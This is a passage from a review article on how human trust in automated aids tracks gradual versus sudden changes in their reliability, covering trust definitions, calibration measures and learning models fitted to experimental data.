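# Gradual and sudden changes in automation reliability and their effect on trust

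## Reliability, trust and the ways reliability can change

Automated aids steer ships, warn pilots of obstacles and advise people on loans, diagnoses and computer code. Few of them stay equally reliable from one year to the next. Sensors fail, new software replaces old, and conditions change from those reflected in the data engineers used to build the aid. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how closely users' trust follows such changes. A common claim is that a slow decline in reliability leaves trust wrong for longer than a sharp failure does. Whether a study supports this claim can depend on how it defines "wrong" and "longer", since each has more than one meaning.

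Suppose an insurance clerk uses a program that marks each difficult claim as valid or doubtful, and the program is right 90% of the time. In one version, the scanner that reads the claim forms develops a fault overnight, and from the next morning the program is right only 60% of the time. In the other, the program's reliability falls gradually to 60% over five months, because people start to make kinds of claims that were rare when engineers built it. The clerk handles about three difficult claims a working day, or roughly 300 over the five months. In both versions the change is *unannounced*, meaning that no message or alarm alerts the clerk to it. An unannounced fall in reliability is also called silent degradation.

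*Reliability* here means the true current probability that the program's next output is correct. It depends on both the program and the claims, since the same code does worse on harder claims. No one can determine it from a single output. At a reliability of 90 in 100, the program still gets one claim in ten wrong on average, and at 60 in 100 it still gets all three of a day's claims right about one day in five. *Perceived reliability* is the clerk's own estimate of that probability.

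Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review whose definition most later studies adopted, define *trust* as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their scheme, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is only one of these beliefs. *Reliance* is the behaviour, here whether the clerk accepts the program's verdict or works the claim out by hand. Trust and reliance are only loosely linked. A clerk may trust the program but not use it because starting it takes too long, or distrust it but use it because the pile of claims is too high. People who are less confident in their own skill also rely on automation more.

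Not all researchers make these distinctions in the same way. In 1994, Victor Riley defined trust as the operator's subjective probability that the automation's next action or decision will be correct (as cited in Jieun Lee, 2020, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*). This definition equates trust with perceived reliability, so two experiments that report results about "trust" may be measuring different quantities.

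*Calibration* is the match between a user's trust in an aid and the aid's true capability. Overtrust is trust above that capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. Calibration of perceived reliability can be measured by subtraction, so an estimate of 85 when the true figure is 60 is 25 points too high. Trust ratings are harder to compare with capability because a 7 on a ten-point scale does not mean 70 correct outputs in 100. A study that collects only ratings can show whether trust rose or fell, but it needs a further assumption to show that trust ended up matching the aid's capability. Lee and See also define *temporal specificity*, which is how closely trust follows the aid's capability from moment to moment and matters a good deal when that capability changes. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only long-run changes, as if it were delayed.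 The *lag* is how far perceived reliability trails the true figure, measured in points or in outputs.

### The courses a change can take

The clerk's scanner is a case of *sudden change*, in which reliability shifts to a new level between one output and the next. Hardware commonly fails this way. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report on cockpit decision aids, gives the example of a circuit breaker that trips and stops a subsystem, so that the aid malfunctions or delivers wrong information. Coding mistakes and bad database entries can have the same effect even when all the hardware works correctly.

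A *gradual change* in reliability happens over many outputs, in steps too small to stand out. In software that learned from examples, the typical cause is ageing data. The cases it handles become less like the examples it learned from, even if its code stays the same.

The *staircase* lies between these and is a series of small sudden changes in one direction. A supplier would produce one by issuing monthly updates, each slightly worse than the last at the clerk's kind of claim. Staircases matter more than their frequency in working life would suggest, because most experiments on "gradual" change use them. An experimenter sets reliability at 90 per cent for one block of trials, 80 for the next and 70 for the one after, and hopes that participants do not notice the steps.

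Reliability can also drop temporarily, as when fog degrades a camera-based aid. Lee and See list weather and poor maintenance among the causes of poor automation performance. They distinguish acute failures, after which capability returns to its old level, from chronic ones, such as a software bug that nobody fixes. The two can look identical while the failure lasts. Engineers have the same difficulty, and Pizza, Strigini and colleagues (1998) treat telling the two apart as a practical problem in fault diagnosis in *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults*. A user who gives up on an aid after a temporary fault ends up undertrusting it once it recovers.

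Finally, reliability can improve. Engineers retrain the claims program on recent cases, and its reliability rises from 60 back to 90, perhaps in one night. If nobody announces the improvement, the clerk is again miscalibrated and now underestimates the program's reliability.

### Three measures of miscalibration

Write $r_t$ for true reliability at output $t$ and $\hat r_t$ for perceived reliability. The gap is $g_t = \hat r_t - r_t$, positive when the user thinks too well of the aid. Three summaries of the gap are in use here, and they need separate names:

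- its largest size, $\max_t |g_t|$;
- its duration, the number of outputs for which $|g_t|$ exceeds a stated tolerance;
- its sum over all outputs, $\sum_t |g_t|$.

The clerk's case shows how far an estimate of reliability can differ from the true figure. After the overnight fault, suppose the clerk's estimate starts at 90 and falls by one point with each claim until it reaches 60. During the five-month decline, suppose the estimate always matches the true figure from 120 claims earlier. Reliability is falling by a tenth of a point per claim, so the estimate is never more than 12 points too high. Both patterns are invented for the arithmetic; the learning models describe how people actually revise their estimates.

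| | Largest gap | Claims with a gap above 10 points | Claims with a gap above 15 points | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight fall | 30 points | 20 | 15 | 465 points |
| Five-month decline | 12 points | 219 | 0 | 3,600 points |

The largest gap between the clerk's trust and the program's reliability is much bigger after the overnight fall than during the slow decline. With a tolerance of 10 points, the gap stays too large for about eleven times as long during the slow decline, but with a tolerance of 15 it is never too large during that decline. So a statement that trust stayed wrong "for longer" has no definite meaning without a stated tolerance. The sum of the gaps, divided by 100, is the number of errors the program is likely to make beyond those the clerk expected, which is about 5 after the overnight fall and 36 over the slow decline.

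This does not show which kind of change is worse. The figures for the slow decline depend almost entirely on the assumed lag, and finding a realistic lag would require measurement. If the clerk trailed by 15 claims instead of 120, the gap would never exceed 1.5 points and the sum would be 450, slightly below the overnight figure.

The same gap between estimated and true reliability can also do more harm in some cases than in others. Suppose the clerk, working alone, gets 75 claims in 100 right. Estimating the program's score at 88 when it is really 80 is harmless, because using the program is the better choice at either number. If the estimate is 78 and the true score is 70, the gap is still eight points, but it leads the clerk to rely on a program that does worse than the clerk would alone. How large a gap is acceptable therefore depends on the task and on the alternative to the aid.

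### What a user has to see

To learn about reliability from experience, the clerk needs to see the program's verdict, find out the correct answer, and notice whether the two differ. Many laboratory tasks let participants do all of this within seconds. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick which of two pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. After each of 40 trials, the screen showed whether the participant's final answer was correct. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, participants could then work out whether the aid had been right.

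Feedback on an agent's performance can still leave its reliability in doubt. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 participants searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside a software agent. The agent reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the odd circles it passed over. Participants saw the true total after every trial, but the agent also varied its route, so a low count could mean either that it had under-reported what it found or that its route had missed the circles.

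Outside the laboratory, people often learn the correct answer late, only for some cases, or never. An investigator may look into every claim that the program marks as doubtful and none that it marks as valid. The clerk then gets feedback about honest customers who were wrongly flagged, but none about frauds that the program missed. If the program became less reliable only by missing more frauds, the clerk would see no evidence of the decline.

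The type of automation also affects how easily people can observe its reliability. Lee and See point out that people can watch an aid that highlights possible targets even while ignoring its advice, but can observe an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump. Someone who has switched to manual control therefore gets no further evidence about the automatic controller. Heavy users can miss evidence too, because people tend to monitor highly trusted automation less often, and errors they don't notice don't lower their estimate of its reliability. Yet monitoring is often the operator's job, and Bainbridge (1983) listed checking that the automatic system is operating correctly among the tasks that automation leaves to the human operator.

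### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Much of the research on trust over time goes back to an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to Yang and colleagues, participants completed 60 trials over three days, including ten training trials, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults occurred at trials 26 and 40. The first lasted one trial, and the second, according to Dekarske and colleagues, lasted through a whole day's trials. Participants had no explanation of the faults and could judge the system only by its performance.

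Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. John Lee (1992) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. Trust recovered after the transient fault. More surprisingly, it also began to recover during the continuous one, as operators came to understand the fault and work around it, though by Jieun Lee's account it did not regain its former level. (Some later driving studies found full recovery.) The pump was no better than before, so the recovery seems to reflect operators' confidence that they could manage the plant despite the fault, and can hardly reflect their estimate of the pump's reliability alone.

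Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings, in which trust depends on its own value one trial earlier as well as on what the plant has just done. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give, and leaving out the random term, it runs

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $T$ is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and $P$ is the combined performance of operator and plant as a percentage of the best possible. $F$ is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for pumps that missed the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent.

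If the largest fault lasts one trial and performance ($P$) holds steady, trust drops by 2.96 points at once. On the next trial it is still 0.50 points below where it would have been without the fault, and the shortfall then shrinks to 0.29 and 0.16, each value 57 per cent of the one before. If the same fault persists, the shortfall grows from 2.96 points to 3.46 and 3.75 and levels off near 4.1. The fault terms in the equation do not restore trust while the fault lasts, so any recovery has to come through $P$, as operators learn to get decent output from a bad pump.

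Moray later told Raeth and Reising that adding values from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. The equation needs only the previous trial's values because the previous trust value already reflects all earlier trials, with older trials counting less. This gives trust inertia, which makes a lag possible. However, the plant's faults were all abrupt, and $F$ measures how far a pump missed its setting, not the probability that an aid's next answer is correct.

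## How people revise their estimate after each success or error

Lee and Moray's equation relates a trust rating to the size of a pump fault. To model perceived reliability, researchers use learning models that psychologists first developed to explain how people learn probabilities from experience. These models use the aid's record so far to predict a person's estimate of its reliability after each output. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these models on one large set of judgements. The models differ mainly in how long past outcomes continue to affect the estimate, which largely determines how the estimate changes when reliability falls gradually or suddenly.

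In the formulas below, $x_t$ is 1 if the aid's $t$-th output was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and $\hat r_t$ is the person's estimate just after learning that outcome. All seven models give successes and errors equal weight, although people may not.

### Averaging the whole record

Suppose a person believes that the aid has a single true reliability that never changes. Learning is then a matter of counting. A Bayesian learner of this kind starts from a beta distribution, a curve over all possible reliabilities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $p$ and $q$. These act like $p$ imaginary successes and $q$ imaginary errors from before the first real output. After $C$ correct outputs and $E$ errors, the belief and its mean are

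$$r \sim \text{Beta}(p+C,\; q+E), \qquad \hat r = \frac{p+C}{p+q+C+E}$$

The order of the outcomes does not affect the final estimate. The $n$th outcome moves the estimate $1/(p+q+n)$ of the way toward that outcome, so the estimate becomes harder to change as the person gains experience. After a sudden fall in reliability, the estimate gets halfway to the new level only after about as many new outcomes as the person had seen before the fall. If the insurance clerk had used the claims program for a year before the scanner fault, the estimate would take another year to fall from 90 to 75. During a slow decline, the estimate equals the average of all outcomes since the first day, and the gap between it and current reliability widens as long as the decline continues.

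A Bayesian learner can also allow for change. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, set out the ideal procedure for a hidden quantity that sometimes jumps. Before each new outcome, the learner mixes the old belief with the possibility that a jump has just happened, and only then weighs the outcome. If a jump has probability $c$ and could lead anywhere in a starting distribution $b_0$, the old belief $b_{t-1}$ becomes

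$$(1-c)\,b_{t-1}(r) + c\,b_0(r)$$

Old evidence therefore never overwhelms new evidence. Participants in the study, who tracked changing probabilities, varied their learning rate over time. This conflicts with simple counting and with the next model, whose rate is constant.

### The delta rule

The delta rule moves the estimate by a constant fraction of the latest surprise:

$$\hat r_t = \hat r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - \hat r_{t-1})$$

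The fraction $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*. Applying the rule again and again gives an average in which older outcomes count for less:

$$\hat r_t = (1-\alpha)^t\,\hat r_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\alpha(1-\alpha)^i\,x_{t-i}$$

With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent, and the one before that about 13 per cent. The latest estimate already summarises earlier outcomes, as trust does in Lee and Moray's equation.

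After a sudden change, the average gap between the estimate and the true reliability shrinks by the fraction $\alpha$ with each outcome, quickly at first and then more slowly. During a steady decline, the estimate eventually trails the true reliability by an average of $1/\alpha$ outputs, measured when the next output arrives. That is five outputs when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and fifty when it is 0.02. Long experience with the aid doesn't change either result.

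The table below shows each model's estimate over the same ten outcomes, starting from 80 per cent. The Bayesian learner has $p=4$ and $q=1$, and the delta rule has a learning rate of 0.2, chosen so that the two estimates change at similar speeds at first.

| Output | Outcome | Fixed-reliability Bayesian | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | right | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| 2 | right | 85.7 | 87.2 |
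| 3 | right | 87.5 | 89.8 |
| 4 | right | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| 5 | right | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| 6 | right | 90.9 | 94.8 |
| 7 | wrong | 83.3 | 75.8 |
| 8 | right | 84.6 | 80.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 78.6 | 64.5 |
| 10 | wrong | 73.3 | 51.6 |

The first error lowers the Bayesian estimate by 7.6 points and the delta-rule estimate by 19. If the same ten outcomes came in reverse order, with the errors bunched at the start, the Bayesian estimate would still finish at 73.3, while the delta-rule estimate would finish at 86.6. If both estimates were near 90 after a hundred outcomes, another error would lower the Bayesian estimate by less than one point and the delta-rule estimate by about 18.

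Three errors in four outputs may mean that the aid has broken, or they may be bad luck. A higher learning rate makes a learner react more strongly in either case, which helps if the aid has broken but is an overreaction if the errors are bad luck.

### Two speeds at once

The two-speed rule, which psychologists call a two-kernel delta rule, is a way round this trade-off. It runs two delta rules side by side from the same starting estimate, a slow one with rate $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$ and a fast one with rate $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$. The person answers from the slow estimate $s_t$ unless the fast estimate $f_t$ has moved away from it by more than a threshold $T$:

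$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} f_t & \text{if } |f_t - s_t| > T \\ s_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A large gap between the slow and fast estimates is a sign that the aid may have changed. In one condition that Strickland and colleagues analysed, the aid's reliability fell from 90 to 30 per cent. The fitted rates averaged 0.04 for the slow estimate and 0.31 for the fast one, and the threshold averaged 29 points. If both estimates stand at 90 when the aid makes an error, the slow one falls to 86 and the fast one to 62. The gap of 24 points is below the threshold, so the answer is the slow estimate, 86. A second error lowers the estimates to 83 and 43. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the answer drops to the fast estimate, 43. If the aid is then right once, the gap narrows to 23 points and the answer returns to the slow estimate, which is now 84.

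This rule predicts quick but uneven adaptation to a sudden fall in reliability, because errors keep arriving close together and the fast estimate repeatedly takes over while the slow one catches up. If reliability instead falls gradually, by a tenth of a point per output as in the clerk's five-month case, the slow estimate trails the truth by about 2.5 points and the fast one by about 0.3. The gap between them, about two points, is far below a threshold of 29, so the decline alone would never switch the person to the fast estimate. Errors that cluster by chance would still trigger the switch, and such clusters become more common as the aid gets worse.

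### Leaving the estimate alone until it fails

Charles Gallistel and colleagues proposed a different account in 2014, in a paper on the perception of probability. They argued that people do not revise an estimate after every outcome. People keep it until the evidence shows that it is wrong, on the principle that what isn't broken needs no fixing. The procedure has several stages:

1. Test whether the outcomes since the last recognised change contradict the current estimate strongly enough to pass a first threshold. If they don't, leave the estimate as it is.
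2. If they do, test whether a new change point would explain the record better. If the evidence passes a second threshold, add one.
3. If it does not, reconsider the most recent change point, and delete it if the evidence now tells against it.
4. Recalculate the estimate from the outcomes since the last change point that remains.

The last stage uses the same formula as the fixed-reliability model, with the counts restarted at the change point:

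$$\hat r = \frac{p + C_{\text{since}}}{p + q + C_{\text{since}} + E_{\text{since}}}$$

The learner also keeps updating its belief about how often reliability changes, which affects how readily it accepts that a new change has happened. After a sudden fall, its estimate of the aid's reliability should stay flat for a while and then jump most of the way to the new level, because the learner no longer counts the aid's good record from before the change. During a slow decline, this pattern should repeat several times, with the estimate staying flat while the aid gets worse and then dropping.

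### Sampling from memory

People may instead keep no running estimate and form one from memory when asked. Strickland and colleagues tested three versions of this idea.

In the simplest recall model, a person recalls a single past outcome, or the belief they held before any experience, and bases their estimate on that alone. The chance of recalling the outcome from $i$ outputs ago is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^i$, the same as its weight under the delta rule. The two models therefore predict the same estimates after both sudden and gradual changes when averaged over many judgements. Their predictions for single judgements are quite different, because in the recall model a person who recalls a success answers 100 and a person who recalls an error answers 0.

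Another version has the person recall either the latest outcome, with some probability $w$, or the average of the whole record, so that the typical answer is

$$w\,x_t + (1-w)\,\bar x_t$$

where $\bar x_t$ is that average, including a contribution from the initial belief. Part of the response to any change, sudden or gradual, is then immediate, and the rest is as sluggish as in the fixed-reliability model.

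In the version called contingent sampling, people base their estimate on what followed earlier runs of outcomes that match the latest one. If the aid has just been right twice, they recall earlier times when it was right twice and what happened next. If there were two such times, one followed by a success and the other by an error, the estimate is 50 per cent. Runs of errors are rare while an aid works well, so after a sudden fall in reliability most memories of such runs are recent, and the estimate after a run of errors adapts fairly fast. In a slow decline, these memories build up only gradually.

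### The test on ship classification

Strickland and colleagues fitted all of these models, plus a baseline in which the estimate never changes, to judgements from 240 Australian students in eight conditions. The data came from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Students sorted ships on a sea chart into six types and could accept or reject an aid's recommendation. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and used a slider to give the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. In most of the experiments, the aid's reliability jumped between levels without notice.

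The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises a model for fitting badly and for having many adjustable parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of judgements and $L$ the likelihood of the judgements under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. The table gives each model's distance from the best score, summed over participants, in three of the eight conditions.

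| Model | Constant at 75% | Temporary drop from 90% to 30% | Temporary drop from 90% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta rule | 387 | 335 | 87 |
| One recalled outcome | 219 | 1,549 | 97 |
| Latest outcome or overall average | 318 | 1,542 | 171 |
| Gallistel's model | 1,416 | 809 | 502 |
| Fixed-reliability Bayesian | 1,122 | 2,645 | 376 |
| Contingent sampling | 4,648 | 3,527 | 3,175 |
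| No updating | 981 | 2,978 | 274 |

The two-speed rule had the best summed score in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, where the aid's reliability alternated between 55 and 95 per cent, starting at 55, the model with one recalled outcome had the best score and the two-speed rule the second best. That result depended heavily on one student with an unusual pattern of answers. Without that student, the two-speed rule had the best score in this condition too.

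The fixed-reliability model did badly even when its assumption was true. In the constant condition, the aid's reliability stayed at 75 per cent throughout, yet the model scored worse than the baseline with no learning. The model weights all outcomes equally, but the latest outcome strongly swayed students whether or not reliability had changed. Contingent sampling failed because each block of ships contained a preset number of correct recommendations, which made an error slightly more likely than usual after a success. A student who learned from such patterns would have lowered the estimate after a success, but the students generally raised it.

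The ordinary delta rule came fairly close but fell short because its single learning rate sets both how far apart the estimates are after a success and after an error, and how quickly the past fades. At a rate of 0.3, the estimate is 30 points higher after a success than after an error, but everything more than ten outcomes old has a combined weight of under 3 per cent, so the estimate cannot reflect a long record. At 0.03 the long record counts, but the difference is only 3 points. The students' judgements reacted strongly to the latest outcome and also drifted slowly towards the aid's true reliability. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the rate freely, the model underpredicted the reaction. When they raised the rate to match the reaction, the model got the slow drift wrong. The two-speed rule can produce the reaction with its fast learner and the drift with its slow one.

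Across the eight conditions, the slow rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 and the fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44. A slow rate of 0.04 would leave the estimate about 25 outputs behind a steady decline, and a rate of 0.01 would leave it about 100 behind. The lag of 120 claims in the clerk's example is therefore just outside this range, if the same rates hold for that kind of decline, which no student faced. Individual answers also varied around the fitted estimate with a standard deviation of 10 to 21 points, so even the best model leaves much of any single judgement unexplained.

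Strickland and colleagues also checked whether a general bias in how people express probabilities could have produced the result. Many people overstate some probabilities and understate others, regardless of what they have learned. When the researchers allowed for this bias, the two-speed rule still ranked first and the ordinary delta rule second.

### Differences between people

Group scores can hide differences in how people learn. For 83 per cent of the students, one model was clearly better than all the others. Depending on the condition, one of the two delta rules was best for 26 to 61 per cent of these students, Gallistel's model for 4 to 37 per cent, and the two memory models that favour recent outcomes for up to 43 per cent combined. The fixed-reliability model was best for no more than 9 per cent in any condition.

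In the experiment that Strickland and colleagues examined most closely, the students whom Gallistel's model fitted best reacted little to the latest outcome, but their estimates still moved towards the true level over time. The students fitted best by the model based on one recalled outcome reacted strongly to the latest outcome. However, that model did not capture visible trends in their answers, so it may have fitted best only because the alternatives were worse.

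The baseline model, which assumes no learning, best described a surprisingly large group of students. The paper's text gives a range of 7 to 47 per cent per condition, but its breakdown shows 4 per cent, or one of about 25 clearly classified students, in the condition with the largest drop. The 47 per cent came from the condition in which reliability fell only from 90 to 70 per cent and then recovered. Some of these students may not have been trying to learn, but the researchers had already excluded 20 people who seemed to be ignoring the question, so disengagement probably doesn't explain every case. The scoring method also favours the baseline when learning is weak, because modelling a small adjustment in noisy answers doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for an extra parameter. Some students classified as not learning may therefore have learned too little to measure. Either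 way, a 20-point fall in reliability over 40 outputs had little effect on the estimates of many people who saw every error.

The experiment made learning easy in some ways, because students had no task besides classifying ships and learned the correct answer every time. In most workplaces people have other things to do, and Strickland and colleagues expect that an operator under pressure may temporarily stop tracking the aid and use an old estimate. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the ships' features. A doctor who knows that a program does badly with certain symptoms can hold several estimates at once, and none of these models covers that. The models also leave out reliance, because the analysis covered only what students believed about the aid and not whether they took its advice.

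### Steps or continuous revision

Gallistel's model scored low in the ship task, but in a series of other experiments nearly everyone seemed to behave as it predicts. In these experiments, a computer draws one ring at a time from a box of red and blue rings, and the participant uses a slider to estimate the hidden proportion of blue rings, which changes during the session. Gallistel and colleagues found that participants left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it, sometimes a long way. They argued that no model that updates after every outcome could reproduce this pattern.

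In the earlier experiments the hidden proportion changed in steps, so participants' stepped estimates might only have mirrored it. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, therefore made the proportion rise and fall smoothly. Participants still held their estimates steady and then changed them abruptly, even when they recognised that the proportion followed a regular cycle. This suggests that a gradual decline in automation reliability could also produce abrupt changes in people's estimates of it. Only four people took part in the version with a regular cycle, so the evidence from that version is limited.

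Mattias Forsgren, Peter Juslin and Ronald van den Berg attribute the steps in participants' estimates largely to the slider. It stayed where the participant had last left it, so repeating an estimate took one click, while changing it meant moving the mouse to the slider, dragging it and returning to the button. A participant could revise a private estimate after every draw but not bother to report small changes. In their 2023 reanalysis of Gallistel's data, delta rules that update at one speed or two fit the judgements best once the model allowed for this reluctance.

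Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg then tested the idea directly in *Further perceptions of probability* (2024). They first tried to repeat the smooth-cycle experiment with 30 people and 2,000 draws each. Their participants were much less accurate than Ricci and Gallistel's, and some showed no clear steps. In a second experiment with 60 people, they varied the effort of moving the slider and told only half of the participants that the contents of the box might change. The table shows the average number of draws between changes of estimate, with the average error in brackets.

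| | Told that the box might change | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Slider follows the mouse | 5.0 draws (26 points) | 7.9 draws (28 points) |
| Participant must drag the slider | 10.1 draws (16 points) | 39.6 draws (31 points) |

The earlier pattern of accurate estimates that move in steps reappeared only when people had both an awkward slider and advance warning. The Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation* concludes that such updating is "neither robust nor general in the way previously asserted". The figure of 39.6 needs some care because two people in that group averaged 126 and 195 draws without a change.

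The slider does not fully explain why people update in steps. Even when it moved with the mouse, participants changed their answer only once every five to eight draws on average. Julia Schirmeister at the University of Waterloo examined the effort explanation separately. According to the Britt Lab's *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024), many of her participants updated in steps, and the effort of moving the slider did not fully explain this. Forsgren and colleagues now favour a mixed theory, in which people track outcomes one by one, hold beliefs about how the process works, and have some rule for when to change the answer they give.

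When participants in Forsgren and colleagues' experiment had to drag the slider, being told that the proportion might change, but not when or in which direction, cut their average error from 31 points to 16. A user who assumes that an automated aid is stable may therefore follow its reliability less closely than one who expects it to vary, even if both see the same outcomes. Forsgren and colleagues also split the error into its sources. Estimates trailing behind the true proportion accounted for only 13 to 20 per cent of it, and changing the estimate too rarely accounted for another 5 to 14 per cent. Most of the error came from other sources, so a person can be badly wrong about a smoothly changing probability for reasons other than lag.

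In the ship task the slider reset to 50 before every judgement, so participants could not repeat an earlier answer by leaving the slider where they had put it. This may be one reason the delta rules did well there. The reset could have biased answers towards 50. Asking people for an estimate after every output may also make them revise it more often than they would at work, where nobody asks for one.

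Experience with an aid could also affect how people revise their estimates. The students judged at most 160 ships, while studies that support Gallistel's model typically include thousands of outcomes per person. Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators who have used an aid for a long time become confident in their estimate and have little reason to devote attention to revising it unless something notable happens. Gallistel's model might describe their learning better. If an aid declines slowly, nothing notable may happen for a long time, and an experienced user's estimate could stay the same while the aid gets worse. The ship experiments cannot test this because every change in reliability was sudden.

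## Why a slow decline takes longer to detect than a sudden drop

Part of the comparison between slow and sudden declines can be calculated. For any course of decline, each learning rule determines the gap between estimated and true reliability, and statistical theory gives the shortest delay with which an observer could detect the decline from the same outcomes. The worked figures below rest on simple assumptions and are not measurements of users.

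### One total for every course of decline

Take an aid whose reliability falls from 90 to 60 per cent, either between one output and the next or in equal steps over 100 outputs. The user starts with the right estimate, sees every outcome, and follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05. Write $e_t = \hat r_{t-1} - r_t$ for the gap when output $t$ arrives. If chance is left aside, so that each outcome counts as its average $r_t$, the delta rule becomes

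$$\hat r_t - \hat r_{t-1} = -\alpha\, e_t$$

Now add up these revisions from the start of the decline until long after its end. On the left, everything cancels except the first and last estimates, and the last one equals the new reliability. Therefore

$$\sum_t e_t = \frac{\hat r_0 - \hat r_N}{\alpha} = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.05} = 6.0$$

The result depends only on the number of unexpected errors. Each one lowers the estimate by 5 points, so it takes six to lower it by 30, whether they occur within a week or over a year.

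The other two measures of miscalibration do depend on the course:

| Fall from 90% to 60% | Largest gap | Outputs with a gap above 5 points | Outputs with a gap above 10 points | Unexpected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 30 points | 35 | 22 | 6.0 |
| Over 100 outputs | 6 points | 69 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Over 300 outputs | 2 points | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

After the sudden fall, the gap between estimated and actual reliability starts at 30 points and shrinks by a twentieth with each output. During the 100-output decline, the gap climbs towards 6 points, passes 5 at the 35th output, and stays above 5 until three outputs after the decline ends. The slow decline leaves the estimate wrong by more than 5 points for about twice as long as the sudden fall does, but never by more than 10. A decline over 300 outputs never produces a gap above 5 points, so even with a 5-point tolerance, a slower decline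 does not always leave the estimate wrong for longer.

In the insurance clerk's case, the sums were about 5 after the overnight fault and about 36 during the five-month decline. Under the delta rule, the first sum would require a learning rate of about 0.065 and the second a rate of about 0.008, so a clerk with a single learning rate could not produce both.

Equal totals can still lead to different losses in correct answers. Suppose the user, like the clerk, gets 75 per cent right alone and relies on the aid whenever its estimated reliability is above that. After the sudden fall, the user relies on the aid for 14 outputs while it is less accurate than the user, and loses about two correct answers. In the 100-output decline, this mistaken reliance lasts for 19 outputs, but the aid is only slightly less accurate than the user during that time, so the loss is about half a correct answer.

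Chance also makes these gaps harder to detect. At a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate for an aid that stays at 90 per cent reliability fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 5 points, because errors sometimes bunch together. At 60 per cent reliability, the standard deviation is about 8 points. The 6-point gap in the slow decline is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation in one person's answers.

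The equal-sum result fails for a learner who also follows the trend. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* modelled how people learned the changing hiding places of animals, using two delta rules, one for an animal's position and one for its drift. When an aid declines steadily, such a learner comes to expect each further fall, and the gap between expected and actual reliability shrinks towards zero. The learner keeps expecting falls for a while after the decline has stopped.

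### A faster response to large surprises

A fixed learning rate performs worst just after a sudden change. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates this with an imaginary share price that jumps from \$10 to \$20. The two-speed rule reduces this weakness, so sudden and slow declines are no longer equal under it.

Suppose, again ignoring chance, that the user keeps a slow estimate with a rate of 0.05 and a fast one with a rate of 0.30, and switches to the fast one when they differ by more than 15 points. After the sudden fall from 90 to 60, the estimates are 15.4 points apart by the third output, so the user switches to the fast one, which is already down to 70. The total of unexpected errors falls from 6.0 to about 4.1, and the user's estimate is more than 5 points too high for 27 outputs instead of 35. In the 100-output decline, the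 two estimates are never more than about 5 points apart, so the user stays with the slow one and the total remains 6.0.

After the sudden fall, the slow estimate keeps dropping while the user relies on the fast one. After 14 outputs the two are again within 15 points of each other, so under the rule the user switches back to the slow estimate. Perceived reliability then rises from 60 to 75, although the aid is no better.

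A 15-point threshold also makes the switch easier to trigger than it seems to be for most people. In seven of the eight conditions in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, the average fitted threshold was between 29 and 35 points. With the average rates from those conditions, a 30-point drop would never move the two estimates far enough apart to trigger the switch if every outcome equalled its average.

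However, each real outcome is either right or wrong, so chance errors can also trigger the switch during a slow decline. With the rates in the worked example and both estimates at 90, a single error is enough because it moves the estimates 22.5 points apart. The true difference between the two totals is probably smaller than the difference between 4.1 and 6.0.

### The fastest possible detection

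The learning rules describe people, who may use the evidence badly. A method that uses the evidence well helps show how much of the delay comes from the evidence itself. The usual choice is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to monitor quality.

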